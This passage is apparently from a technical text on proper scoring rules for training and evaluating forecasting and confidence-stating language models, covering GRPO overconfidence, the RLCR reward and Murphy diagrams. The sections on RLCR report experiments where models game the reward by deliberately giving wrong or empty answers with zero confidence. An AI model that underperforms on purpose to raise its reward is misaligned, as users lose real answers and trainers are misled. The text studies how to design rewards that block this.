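The sum on the right is the Brier loss over all options, so the agent's movement is on average half the downward slope of that loss, even though the agent isn't told the right answer when it draws a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* credits this observation to Anthony Maio, who built the small open decision model eve-rlcd. The program has to treat the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it computes the movement.

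Like the Brier rule, the method is also slow near certainty. For a yes-or-no question, half the summed Brier loss is (q − x)², so the logit's average movement matches the Brier column in the table above. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the agent reports 0.999. It draws "yes" almost every time, and these draws hardly move the logit. About once in a thousand draws it picks "no", which can move the logit by almost a full unit, and these rare draws produce half of the average movement.

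The same derivation gives a reward that follows the logarithmic loss. The agent receives 1/qₐ if the drawn option is right and nothing if it is wrong, so the average movement is the slope of ln q for the right option. This removes the slowness on average but makes the rewards very uneven. An agent that gives the right option a probability of 0.001 receives a reward of 1,000 once in every 1,000 draws on average, and nothing in the others. When the agent learns only from its own draws, much of the logarithmic rule's speed advantage therefore depends on rare, very large rewards.

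*Narrow Decision Models* uses the direct method because its training data includes the right answers. This method has the same optimum as training on random draws, but avoids their noise. Laya, another open decision model, adds random noise to its logits and uses a strictly proper score of the resulting probabilities as the reward. On average, its training updates follow the slope of a smoothed version of the score.

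### Drawing the report itself

A language model that writes "70%" at the end of its reasoning also samples that report from a probability distribution over the numbers it could write. The training program can't compute the gradient of the loss through sampled text, so it uses the score of the written number as a reward.

In this setting, the Brier rule gives a stronger incentive to correct a report the further it is from the true probability, even near certainty. For an event with a true probability of 0.5, writing 98% instead of 99% lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.0097, while writing 59% instead of 60% lowers it by 0.0019. The difference is greater under the logarithmic rule, where the same changes lower the expected loss by 0.34 and 0.004. However, training can reinforce the change to 98% only if the model sometimes writes 98%.

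Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained language models this way with a logarithmic reward. The model answered a trivia question and then, with that answer fixed, stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Only the confidence earned a reward, so training gave the model no incentive to change its answers. To keep the reward finite, the program limited the corresponding probability to between slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

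The main experiment used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Training reduced its expected calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. After training, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, up from 59%, counting ties as half. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activity had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.019, but ranked right answers above wrong ones less often, 82% of the time.

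The improvement varied between models and subjects. The calibration error of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was still 0.148 after training, down from 0.533. The main model also became better calibrated on medical exam questions without training on them, but its calibration error on common-sense questions barely changed, from 0.282 to 0.293. The experiments show that a logarithmic reward can work well with written confidence, but the main comparisons don't include a Brier reward.

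### Dividing by the spread of the group

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the reward to expect. Another popular algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't need this estimate. The program has the model answer the same question several times, scores all the answers against the same outcome and converts each reward r into

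(r − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely.

Subtracting the mean does no harm. Ye and colleagues prove that, for any proper rule, it keeps the direction of the average movement and multiplies its length by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can be harmful because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

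Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this with a logarithmic reward in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability, and used a simple model that could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99 for each category. GRPO drove the report to 1% in every category with a true probability below one half, and to 99% in every category above it. When GRPO ran without the division, the reports matched the true probabilities, as did those from PPO and from a third method that compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group.

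The expected calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. The higher figure is about what extreme reports should produce, since the true probabilities were drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Those above one half average 0.75, which is 0.24 below a report of 0.99. Over many such categories, the extreme reports would have an average Brier loss of 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. Their average logarithmic loss would be 1.16, compared with 0.69 from always reporting 0.5. Accuracy, the share of questions where the report falls on the correct side of one half, was the same for all methods, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

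In the second experiment, which used real data, Bereket and Leskovec trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 for GRPO with the division and between 0.036 and 0.040 for the three other methods. They compared all four at the point in training where the other three did best, after GRPO's validation results had started to get worse. Stopping GRPO earlier would therefore have given a smaller error.

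Bereket and Leskovec attribute this to the spread of rewards within a group. Once most reports are above one half, the rewards differ more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by that spread therefore shrinks the penalties for high reports more than the rewards for them. This makes higher reports more likely, which widens the difference further. Their calculations for a Brier reward gave the same pattern, and they expect it for strictly proper rules in general, although all their training runs used the logarithmic reward.

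### Why the scoring rule drops out

The problem is easiest to see in a group of two. Suppose the two answers report 0.6 and 0.7. Under every strictly proper rule, 0.7 scores better if the event happens and 0.6 scores better if it doesn't. After the division, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how far apart their scores were. The answer 0.7 therefore gets, on average,

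p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is positive whenever p is above one half. Even if the true probability is 0.6, training makes the agent more likely to report 0.7 and less likely to report 0.6. The division preserves only the order of the two scores, which is the same under every strictly proper rule.

For large groups, Ye and colleagues derive the report that training favours at a given moment. Let pₖ be the probability of outcome k given the agent's information, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the scores that the agent's possible reports would get if k happened. The program then moves the agent towards a shifted target, in which outcome k has the probability

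[pₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [pⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)].

The weighting result applies here, because dividing by a number that depends on the outcome weights the outcomes differently. The target is correct only if the spread is the same for every outcome.

A short calculation shows what happens on a yes-or-no question when the reports in a group lie close together, with a small spread s around q. If the event happens, the reward rises with the report at the rate (1 − q)·w(q), where w is the rule's weight function. If it doesn't happen, the reward falls at the rate q·w(q). The spreads of the rewards are therefore (1 − q)·w(q)·s and q·w(q)·s. If ε is negligible, dividing each rate by its own spread gives an average push on the report of

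p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s.

The weight function cancels, so this holds for any proper rule with a smooth, positive weight. The push is proportional to the slope of the client's linear payment for rain forecasts, which was 0.4 at a belief of 0.7. Replacing the Brier rule with the logarithmic or spherical rule would not correct the push.

Here the odds of the shifted target are the odds in the belief multiplied by the odds in the current report. If the belief is 0.7 and the reports are already close to 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and it keeps moving towards 1. If the reports are spread evenly over the range, as they may be early in training, the two spreads are equal under the Brier and logarithmic rules, and a large group has the correct target.

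With three or more options, the weight function no longer cancels, and the rules can differ. Suppose the belief is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reports in a large group differ from it only by small, independent random changes of equal size in the three logits. After rounding, the shifted target is 0.85, 0.09 and 0.07 under the Brier rule and 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04 under the logarithmic rule. Both rules exaggerate the probability of the most likely option, and the logarithmic rule also cuts that of the least likely option by more than half. Ye and colleagues point out that the division need not cause overconfidence. Depending on the spreads, it can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between options.

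Engineers can safely divide by any positive number that doesn't depend on the outcome, since this changes only the length of the step.

### Forecasting agents trained on real events

Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model on a Brier reward in 2025. *FutureWorld* (2026), which presents a system for training agents on live forecasting questions, reports that their work substantially improved the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each prompt contained information gathered beforehand, so training did not teach the model to look for evidence. According to Ye and colleagues, Turtel's team also left out the division by the standard deviation.

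AlphaBet, a system by Ye and colleagues, includes the search for evidence in its training. The agent, based on the language model GLM-4.5-Air, searches an archive of news articles, reads some of them, runs calculations and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts the same event on several dates, each time seeing only articles published by that date. The training set has 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date, and the agent makes 16 attempts at each combination. The reward is minus the Brier loss, with penalties for badly formatted answers. The program subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

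Ye and colleagues compare the agent with a forecaster that makes the best use of the whole archive. They prove that, under every strictly proper rule, the agent's expected extra loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from relevant articles the agent didn't find, and the second comes from reporting something other than what the articles it found support. The size of each part depends on the rule.

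Improvements in finding evidence and in using it were measured separately. Several models that could not search read the articles that the agent had found before training and those it had found after. The articles found after training lowered the average Brier loss by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the model. With the same articles, the trained agent's loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained agent's. When neither agent saw any articles, the gap was still 0.035, so only the remaining 0.025 or so points to better use of the evidence. Training on one date per event reduced the average loss on new events from 0.731 to 0.668, and training on all dates reduced it to 0.626.

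In the same study, Ye and colleagues trained four versions of the agent: two with a Brier reward and two with a logarithmic reward. Each pair had one version with the division and one without, and the other settings were the same within the pair. The table gives the results at training step 39 for 3,188 forecasts. Invalid forecasts receive the worst possible loss, and lower values are better in every row.

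| | Brier reward, with division | Brier reward, without | Logarithmic reward, with division | Logarithmic reward, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid forecasts | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Brier loss | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Logarithmic loss | 2.005 | 1.515 | 2.127 | 1.542 |

The division made both losses worse under both rewards. It did not significantly change how often the outcome rated most probable was the right one in either pair of runs. On forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, the losses rose mostly because the agents had become overconfident, which made their calibration worse. Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so the overconfidence caused by the division was not limited to yes-or-no events.

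The damage from the division differs more between the two rewards than the table suggests. Under the Brier reward, the division also produced many more invalid forecasts, each with a Brier loss of 2. Excluding invalid forecasts, the average Brier loss is about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it. Under the logarithmic reward, the figures are 0.78 and 0.68, a gap more than twice as large. This comparison is rough because each average covers a slightly different set of forecasts.

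The two runs without the division come closest to a direct comparison of the Brier and logarithmic rewards. The Brier-trained agent did slightly better on both losses, even the logarithmic one, but the gaps shrink to about 0.01 when invalid forecasts are left out. Ye and colleagues were testing the effect of the division, not the difference between the rewards, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, not between training runs. The logarithmic reward also had the floor that makes it slightly improper. With gaps this small, there is no good reason here to prefer either reward for training such an agent.

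## Adding a score for confidence to a reward for correct answers

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is predicting whether its own answer is right. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't control whether it rains, the model can make the outcome certain by deliberately giving a wrong answer. If the reward depends only on the score for confidence, a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 earns the best possible score.

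Damani and colleagues tested a reward based only on the Brier loss of a model's stated confidence. They used it to further train a model that had reached 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. Accuracy fell to 0%. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its Brier loss and calibration error were both zero.

One way to prevent this is to let the reward change only the text in which the model assesses and states its confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, but such training cannot improve the answers. Damani and colleagues wanted one reward that would improve both accuracy and calibration, so they added a bonus for correct answers.

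### The RLCR reward

They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let x be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

x − (q − x)².

A correct answer with confidence 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.64. A wrong answer with confidence 0 gets 0.

If an agent's answer is right with probability p and it reports p as its confidence, it expects to gain p from the bonus and lose p(1 − p) on the Brier term, for a net reward of p². Suppose it can choose between answers that are right with probability 0.6 and 0.3. Under the Brier term alone, the worse answer does better, with an expected loss of 0.21 compared with 0.24. With the bonus, the better answer has an expected reward of 0.36 and the worse one 0.09. Because p² rises with p, the agent does best by giving its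 most probable answer and stating the true probability that it is right.

### How large the bonus has to be

The same calculation works for any proper rule L and any bonus λ. An honest agent expects

λp − H(p),

where H is the honest loss. The slope of this expression is λ − H′(p), and by the theorem on honest losses H′(p) equals L(p, 1) − L(p, 0). The expected reward therefore rises with p everywhere only if L(p, 1) − L(p, 0) never exceeds λ. Since H is a dome, its slope is greatest at p = 0, so that is the only point to check. For the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules, the bonus has to be at least as large as the loss from giving probability 0 to something that happens.

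*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the condition to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. A right answer must then earn at least as much as a wrong answer when both are stated with almost no confidence.

The table gives the expected reward for an honest best effort. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 in every column.

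| Chance of being right | Brier, λ = 1 | Spherical, λ = 1 | Logarithmic, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

With a bonus of 1, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward under the logarithmic rule whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. A larger bonus lowers this break-even point but never removes it, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. With a bonus of 5, deliberate failure still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below about 0.018.

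The Brier rule also fails if the bonus λ is too small. Its expected reward is p² − (1 − λ)p, which is negative whenever p is below 1 − λ. A bounded rule guarantees only that a large enough bonus exists.

When a reward fails the condition, the agent's best choice is either to be correct as often as it can or never to be correct. This is because the curve λp − H(p) is bowl-shaped, so its highest point between 0 and the agent's best p is at one of the two ends.

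### The scale of the rule now matters

Scoring rules that differ only in scale are normally equivalent, but adding a fixed bonus for correct answers makes the scale matter. The losses in Brier's original version are twice as large, so using it with a bonus of 1 has the same effect as halving the bonus. The model then scores better by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being correct is below one half.

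The same problem can be harder to see in a weighted sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes RLCR with weight α on correctness and 1 − α on one minus the Brier loss, for any α from 0 to 1. Dividing by 1 − α gives a correctness bonus of α/(1 − α), so the reward is safe only if α is at least one half. With α = 0.3, an agent that is right half the time expects 0.675 from an honest attempt and 0.70 from a deliberate failure.

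The logarithmic rule becomes safe if the designer also limits the range of confidence that can be reported. If confidence must lie between m and 1 − m, the bonus has to be at least ln((1 − m)/m), which is 2.9 when m is 5% and 4.6 when m is 1%. Tan and colleagues trace such limits to a 1966 paper on educational testing by Emir Shuford and two co-authors, who also considered a constant bonus for including the right answer.

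A designer might even want a model to give up on questions it will probably get wrong. A Brier reward with a bonus of 0.7 for correct answers makes giving up the better choice when the model's chance of being right is below 30%, but it gives gibberish the same reward as an honest "I don't know". A separate reward for abstaining avoids this, though it teaches the model less about confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told it never to abstain, its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.31.

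### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and one of the two from another third, so that the model would meet many questions it couldn't answer reliably. They used GRPO without the harmful division by the standard deviation. They tested the model on 1,000 questions that kept both needed paragraphs, and on six other sets of questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

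| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little or no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error halved but remained large. Asking the model to discuss its uncertainty was not enough to produce the improvement. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 when it discussed its uncertainty, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without doing so.

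In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, training with RLCR gave 72.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.10, while training with the correctness reward gave almost the same accuracy, 72.9%, but a calibration error of 0.26. A separate classifier that judged the correctness-trained model's answers also had a calibration error of 0.10, and it was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's advantage over the classifier was that it needed only one model.

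### The Brier and logarithmic versions compared

Damani and colleagues built a guessing task to test whether the logarithmic version fails in practice. Five options have unknown probabilities. The model sees between zero and five past draws, predicts the next one and states its confidence. The prompt also allows the model to answer −1, which is never right, with confidence 0 if it is very unsure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such tasks with each reward.

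The model trained with the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic version answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%.

The model's behaviour was the best response to the reward. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely at the start, then even after five identical draws the chance that the next one matches is only 6/10. This is below the break-even point of 0.65, so no task in the set would reward an honest guess. The alternative was also in the prompt, so the model didn't have to discover it. The experiment confirms that training can find the loophole when it is easy to see and always raises the expected reward.

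On HotpotQA the logarithmic version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and its calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.03. The accuracy gap is 26 questions out of 1,000, which could plausibly be chance, and each figure comes from a single trained model. The test also contained no questions with missing paragraphs, so this accuracy figure would not show whether the logarithmic model had learned to give up only on those.

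Damani and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to judge answers that were already fixed, one with the logarithmic loss and one with the Brier loss. Because these classifiers could not improve their scores by giving wrong answers, the comparison isolates the rule's effect on confidence. Their Brier losses were equal on the kind of question they had trained on. On unfamiliar questions, neither rule was consistently better. The logarithmic classifier had the lower Brier loss after training on HotpotQA (0.27 compared with 0.32), and the Brier classifier had the lower loss after training on mathematics (0.28 compared with 0.34).

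### Deliberate failure on ordinary questions

Tan and colleagues found that the loophole also matters outside artificial tasks, which the HotpotQA result had left open. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on several sets of questions and sorted the test questions by difficulty. HotpotQA-Modified is their version of the set with missing paragraphs, and its hard questions lack both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of mathematics problems. The table gives percent accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions, with the bonuses converted to the scale used above.

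| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 |
| Brier, λ = ½ | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 |
| Logarithmic, λ = 1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 |
| Logarithmic, λ = 5.3, limited reports | 95 / 74 / 31 | 53 / 41 / 43 | 63 / 42 / 21 |

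The size of the bonus explains these results better than the choice of rule. Models trained with either rule kept their accuracy when the bonus was large enough, and fell to zero accuracy on DeepMath-103K when it was too small. On HotpotQA-Modified, the models trained with too small a bonus lost accuracy at every level of difficulty and lost the largest share on the hard questions. Some of their answers were "Unknown" with confidence 0.

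The break-even point does not always predict whether a model will give up on hard questions. For the Brier rule with half the bonus, the break-even point is 0.5. The model was right on only about a third of the hard BigMath questions, so it should have given up on them, but its accuracy hardly changed. Most BigMath questions were easy enough that an honest attempt brought more reward than giving up, and perhaps the model never learned to treat the hard ones differently. Tan and colleagues leave to future work when training leads a model to the loophole.

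The two studies also produced different results for the logarithmic rule with a bonus of 1. The 7-billion-parameter model of Damani and colleagues stayed near 60% on complete HotpotQA questions, while the 3-billion-parameter model of Tan and colleagues fell from 63% to 20% on comparable ones. The studies differed in model, length of training and answer format, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results. A single run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that an unsafe reward is harmless. None of the models in either study had more than 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model could be either more or less likely to collapse. It would be right more often, so honest attempts would earn more reward, but it might also learn sooner that failing earns more reward on questions it is unlikely to get right.

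### Safe rewards that still train different agents

If a reward passes the condition, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward, but it may raise it only slightly. Under RLCR, raising the chance from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. A reward for correctness alone adds 0.10 in both cases. An agent deciding where to spend its effort would therefore neglect hard questions more under RLCR than under a reward for correctness alone. A larger bonus for correct answers reduces this imbalance but also makes the confidence score a smaller part of the reward.

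Tan and colleagues tested a safe reward with an even weaker incentive on hard questions. A right answer with confidence q earns q, and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), so an honest agent with probability p of being right expects p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.4 this is 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR. Accuracy on DeepMath-103K was 33% on easy questions, 23% on medium and 29% on hard, far below the 53%, 39% and 42% under the correctness reward. The weak incentive may be part of the reason, although accuracy on the other sets fell only slightly.

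Every safe reward can be built from a simple quiz that Adam Kalai and three co-authors proposed for language models. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the scores from such quizzes over all values of t, with any weights, gives a safe reward, and that every safe reward is such a sum plus, at most, fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. RLCR gives the quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so it puts more weight on quizzes with low thresholds.

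The Brier rule penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but other weights do not. Tan and colleagues compared RLCR with safe rewards that penalize one error more than the other, using three models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models. The exception was one model on DeepMath-103K, where it often failed to write its answers in the required format. Replacing the Brier rule can therefore change whether a trained model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence, even if the new reward is also safe.

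### Repeating RLCR on other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, the calibration error was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after training on correctness alone. With Qwen3-8B, the errors were 0.23 and 0.36. In both cases, accuracy after RLCR was within one point of accuracy after training on correctness alone.

Later work has mostly kept the original formula. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, subtracts the one-number Brier loss from a correctness reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which is about training models to reason about a distribution of answers, presents RLCR with the same bonus of 1.

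One attempt to reproduce the effect failed. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several runs that trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on trivia questions with an RLCR-style reward. In the longest run, of 437 steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning on these runs, and they conclude only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting.

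One possible reason is that the incentive was small. At an accuracy of 76%, lowering every stated confidence from 0.92 to 0.76 would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, while a right answer at a confidence of 0.92 earned 1.84 more than a wrong one. Such a small gain is hard to detect against differences of that size, especially if the model seldom states a lower confidence that training could reinforce.

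## Comparing agents by their scores

People who run forecasting contests or choose between trained models usually compare average losses on a set of events with known outcomes. Which agent comes first can depend on which proper rule they use.

### One bad report in ten

Suppose ten events all happen. Agent A gave nine of them a probability of 0.9 each and the tenth 0.001. Agent B gave each of the ten a probability of 0.65.

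| Rule | Mean loss, A | Mean loss, B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.109 | 0.123 | A |
| Spherical | 0.105 | 0.120 | A |
| Logarithmic | 0.786 | 0.431 | B |

Under the Brier rule, A gains 0.11 on B in each of the nine good forecasts, about 1.01 in total, and loses 0.88 to B on the tenth, bad one, so A comes first. Under the logarithmic rule, A gains 2.93 in total on the nine and loses 6.48 on the tenth, so B comes first. The logarithmic rule puts B first only if A gave the tenth event a probability below about 0.035. If A had given it 0.04, A would have come first under all three rules.

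Ten events are too few to justify preferring either agent. The difference between the mean losses is about a seventh of its standard error under the Brier rule and about half under the logarithmic rule. With 10,000 events in the same proportions, both differences would be too large to attribute to chance, but the rules would still favour different agents.

### The loss at every cut-off

Schervish showed that every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses from simple decisions, one for each cut-off between 0 and 1. An agent with the lower average loss at every cut-off therefore has the lower average loss under every proper rule. The converse also holds, because a proper rule can put nearly all its weight on any one cut-off.

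*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm et al., 2015) plots the agent's average loss at each cut-off, with the cut-off on the horizontal axis. The paper calls this graph a Murphy diagram, after Murphy, who drew similar graphs of the economic value of forecasts in 1977. One agent is at least as good as another under every proper rule exactly when its curve is nowhere above the other's.

All ten events happened, so the only possible mistake is failing to take a precaution, which loses 1 − c when the report is below the cut-off c. B's curve is zero up to a cut-off of 0.65, where it jumps to 0.35 and then falls in a straight line to zero at a cut-off of 1. A's curve is zero up to 0.001, where it jumps to almost 0.1. It then slopes down to 0.01 at 0.9, jumps back to 0.1 and follows B's curve from there. B's curve is lower between 0.001 and 0.65, and A's is lower between 0.65 and 0.9.

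| Cut-offs | Lower curve | Advantage, Brier | Advantage, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.65 | B | 0.088 | 0.648 |
| 0.65 to 0.9 | A | 0.101 | 0.293 |

Cut-offs below 0.05 account for 0.39 of B's advantage under the logarithmic rule but only 0.01 under the Brier rule. These cut-offs apply to decisions in which a risk of one in twenty is enough to justify a precaution. Someone who faces many such decisions has good reason to prefer B, while someone who acts only when an event is fairly likely should prefer A.

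*Proper Scoring Rules* describes a comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) of day-ahead solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a mean Brier loss of 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. Under the logarithmic rule, Trinity's mean loss was 0.587 and the Korean agency's was infinite, which means the agency at least once gave probability 0 to an outcome that then occurred. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had a Brier loss of 0.144, and its Murphy curve lay below the Korean agency's, so no proper rule would rank the Korean agency ahead of it on this record.

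### When every rule gives the same order

We can sometimes tell that two curves won't cross without drawing them. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, consider two agents that both report the true probability given their information, where one knows everything the other knows. The better-informed agent then has an expected loss at least as low under every proper rule. Under a strictly proper rule, the two tie only if the extra information never changes the probability. This holds because the expected loss from honest reporting is a concave function of the probability, so new information never raises it on average. Every proper rule rewards finding out more for the same reason.

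*Proper Scoring Rules* simulated 200 events whose probabilities depended on two signals. Four forecasters each reported the correct probability given what they could see.

| Signals seen | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| First | 0.213 | 0.613 |
| Second | 0.167 | 0.499 |
| Both | 0.116 | 0.355 |

The theorem covers every pair here except the two forecasters with one signal each, since neither sees the other's signal. The rules still rank that pair the same way, and an older idea explains why. A calibrated agent's expected loss is the average height of the dome over its reports. If we can turn one calibrated agent's reports into another's by splitting some of them into a higher and a lower report that average to the original, the second agent's reports are more spread out, so its expected loss is lower under every strictly proper rule.

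In 1983, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg compared forecasters this way, using what *Foresight Arena* calls a refinement ordering. They also described it as sufficiency, meaning that someone with the more refined reports could imitate the other agent by adding random noise to those reports. In the simulation, the second signal varies more than the first, and the reports based on it are more spread out in this sense.

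Many pairs of calibrated agents can't be ordered this way. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. One test gives a certain diagnosis in 30% of cases and no information in the rest, so an agent that uses it reports 0, 1 or 0.5. An agent that uses a second test reports either 0.2 or 0.8 for every patient. If both agents have unlimited data and make no errors, their expected losses are as follows.

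| Rule | Test that settles 30% of cases | Test that moves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| Spherical | 0.205 | 0.175 |
| Logarithmic | 0.485 | 0.500 |

The Murphy curves cross at cut-offs of about 0.29 and 0.71. The second test is better for decisions between those values, and the first is better outside them, where a doctor has to be nearly sure before treating a patient or sending one home.

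*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) gives three conditions under which every suitable loss ranks two forecasters in the same order. The forecasters' models must be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of each model gives the true probabilities. The models must also be free of estimation error, and one forecaster must know everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the order generally depends on the loss.

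The two medical tests violate only the condition on information. The condition on models fails if the true probability is 0.1 but one agent always reports 0.01 and the other always reports 0.25. The Brier and logarithmic rules rank those two reports in opposite orders, as in the earlier example of restricted reports.

Estimation error can also make the Brier and logarithmic rules rank two agents differently. Suppose the true probability is 0.05, and one agent reports the frequency it saw in 20 past cases while another always reports 0.15. The first agent's expected Brier loss is lower, 0.050 compared with 0.058. But there is a 36% chance that the event happened in none of the 20 cases, in which case the first agent reports 0. Its expected logarithmic loss is therefore infinite, while the other agent's is 0.25.

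Trained agents rarely meet all three conditions, since they learn from limited data, have limited networks and often look up different evidence. But a violation doesn't have to change the order. In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krueger (2016) studied models fitted under many different rules and concluded that the choice of rule may not matter even when the model is misspecified. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), using forecasts of world events, noted that researchers often reach the same conclusions under the few popular rules, but found that conclusions varied greatly over a wider family of strictly proper rules. Agreement between the Brier and logarithmic rules is therefore useful evidence about an order, but other proper rules may still give a different one.

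### Beating the base rate

A common test for an agent is whether it has a lower loss than the base rate, the forecast that gives every event the overall frequency. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can pass this test under the Brier rule even when people who act on its forecasts would do better to ignore them.

In their example, half of the events happen. The agent reports only 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, so its Brier loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always reporting the base rate. A user of the forecasts has to bet on every event. A bet on "yes" wins 0.9 if the event happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet on "no" wins 0.1 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. A user who knows only the base rate always bets on "yes" and earns 0.4 per event on average. A user who trusts the agent bets on "yes" when it reports 1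 and "no" when it reports 0, and earns an average of 0.3 per event, which is 0.1 less than she would earn using only the base rate.

Events to which the agent gives probability 0 happen 20% of the time, and "yes" is the better bet whenever the probability is above 10%, so the agent's forecast leads to the wrong bet. In a Murphy diagram, the agent's curve is flat at 0.1, while the curve for the base rate rises from zero to 0.25 in the middle and falls back to zero. The base rate therefore has the lower loss at cut-offs below 0.2 and above 0.8, which includes the bet's cut-off of 0.1.

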